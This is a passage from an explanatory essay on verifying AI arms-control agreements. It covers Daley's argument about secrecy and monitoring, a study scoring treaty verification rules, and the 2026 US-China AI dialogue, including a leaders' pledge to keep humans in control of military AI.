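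He then argues that secrecy, doubt and demands for access reinforce each other. For example, the building in State B might turn out to be a lawful AI data centre that B failed to list. A asks for hourly records of what its chips do. B worries that these would reveal when it runs experiments and which jobs are military, so it offers monthly totals. A four-day run would use about 13 per cent of the month's capacity, so it could go undetected if the totals are accurate only to within 15 per cent. Opponents of the treaty in A's legislature point this out and demand the hourly records and more. B concludes that A wanted its secrets from the start.

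Daley thinks AI speeds up the loop because the analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless data. B has to consider what A may learn from stored records in five years, using better AI systems. A stronger monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, which is a reason to doubt that better technology will let inspectors learn more about compliance while intruding less.

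Daley supports the loop with reasoning and history but doesn't measure it. The 150-kiloton dispute suggests that governments can also reverse the loop, since the Senate approved that treaty two years after the joint measurements of 1988. The readings had improved by then, but so had relations between the two governments, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the approval.

Daley's own remedies aim to slow the loop. Monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A panel that both sides trust should test claims about evasion against scenarios agreed beforehand, and publish its conclusions with their uncertainty but without the methods. A new demand for access would then have to be based on something the panel had tested. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined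 government, and these safeguards cannot limit what spies learn elsewhere. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and AI negotiators will not have that long.

He also suggests a weaker agreement than a capability ceiling. Each state would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, with no limit on how capable the models could be. Nobody would have to prove that a model lacks an ability, although the parties would still have to look for undeclared runs. This would suit two states that fear surprise and don't expect a small lead to last, but a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent would have no reason to declare its runs.

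Data on past treaties also points to politics. *Trust but Quantify*, a 2026 study by Wan, Miars and colleagues for the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score is based on six features, including the number of mechanisms, how deep inspectors can go, who the inspectors are, and whether inspections start automatically. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other, scored 36.5.

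Two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, START I at 58.7 and New START at 56.8, followed by the 1987 missile treaty at 53.7. All three were between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Wan and colleagues inferred the importance of symmetry from the ranking, since it was not one of the six features they scored. They also chose the weights, and the work came out of a two-day event. The 2015 deal with Iran ranked fourth, with a score of 48.8. In that deal, six powers and the European Union imposed strict checks on one much weaker state. Pressure from stronger states can apparently also produce strict verification, though the United States abandoned the deal after three years.

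For AI, Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and automatic triggers are more feasible than deep access to models and training data. If they are right, real inspectors may only be able to query models, as in the invented case, and the doubt about declared models will be permanent. The balance between the two leading powers is also unsettled. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That gap is small enough for both countries to fear surprise, but they may still want different rules.

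### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, so they have no agreed rule for inconclusive evidence and no one appointed to decide. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men run their countries' trade negotiations, so either government could easily use a future dispute about compliance as leverage in tariff talks.

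On 25 September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and another meeting in November. The passages on AI do not mention limits, inspections or verification. The governments also use different names for the subject, which the White House calls "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) adds that Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

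Bessent came closest to verification in a November speech. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Agreed test methods would be useful to a treaty, because a model's score can depend heavily on how the testers count cheating. But a state can explain its test methods without letting anyone else test its models. The incident channel would help in a case like State B's, since A could ask about the building before making an accusation.

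Trump and Xi went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

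This is also a promise that something is absent, and it may be harder to check than a capability ceiling. An inspector who watched an officer approve a strike still couldn't tell whether the officer had weighed the machine's recommendation or just accepted it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders without clearly defined limits could rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. In effect, each side has accepted the other's declaration with no right to inspect.

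Washington and Beijing scheduled a round of their AI dialogue for November 27. On November 24, the scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an outcome or confirmed that the meeting took place. There is no public evidence that the two sides have discussed verifying limits on AI. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which leaves little room for an international inspectorate.

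The United States tightened its chip export controls in November and moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing issued that warning on 4 December. According to the same article, Alibaba is training its next leading model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips. American sales records will therefore cover a shrinking share of the chips that inspectors would have to count in China, so a reliable register would have to start inside Chinese factories.
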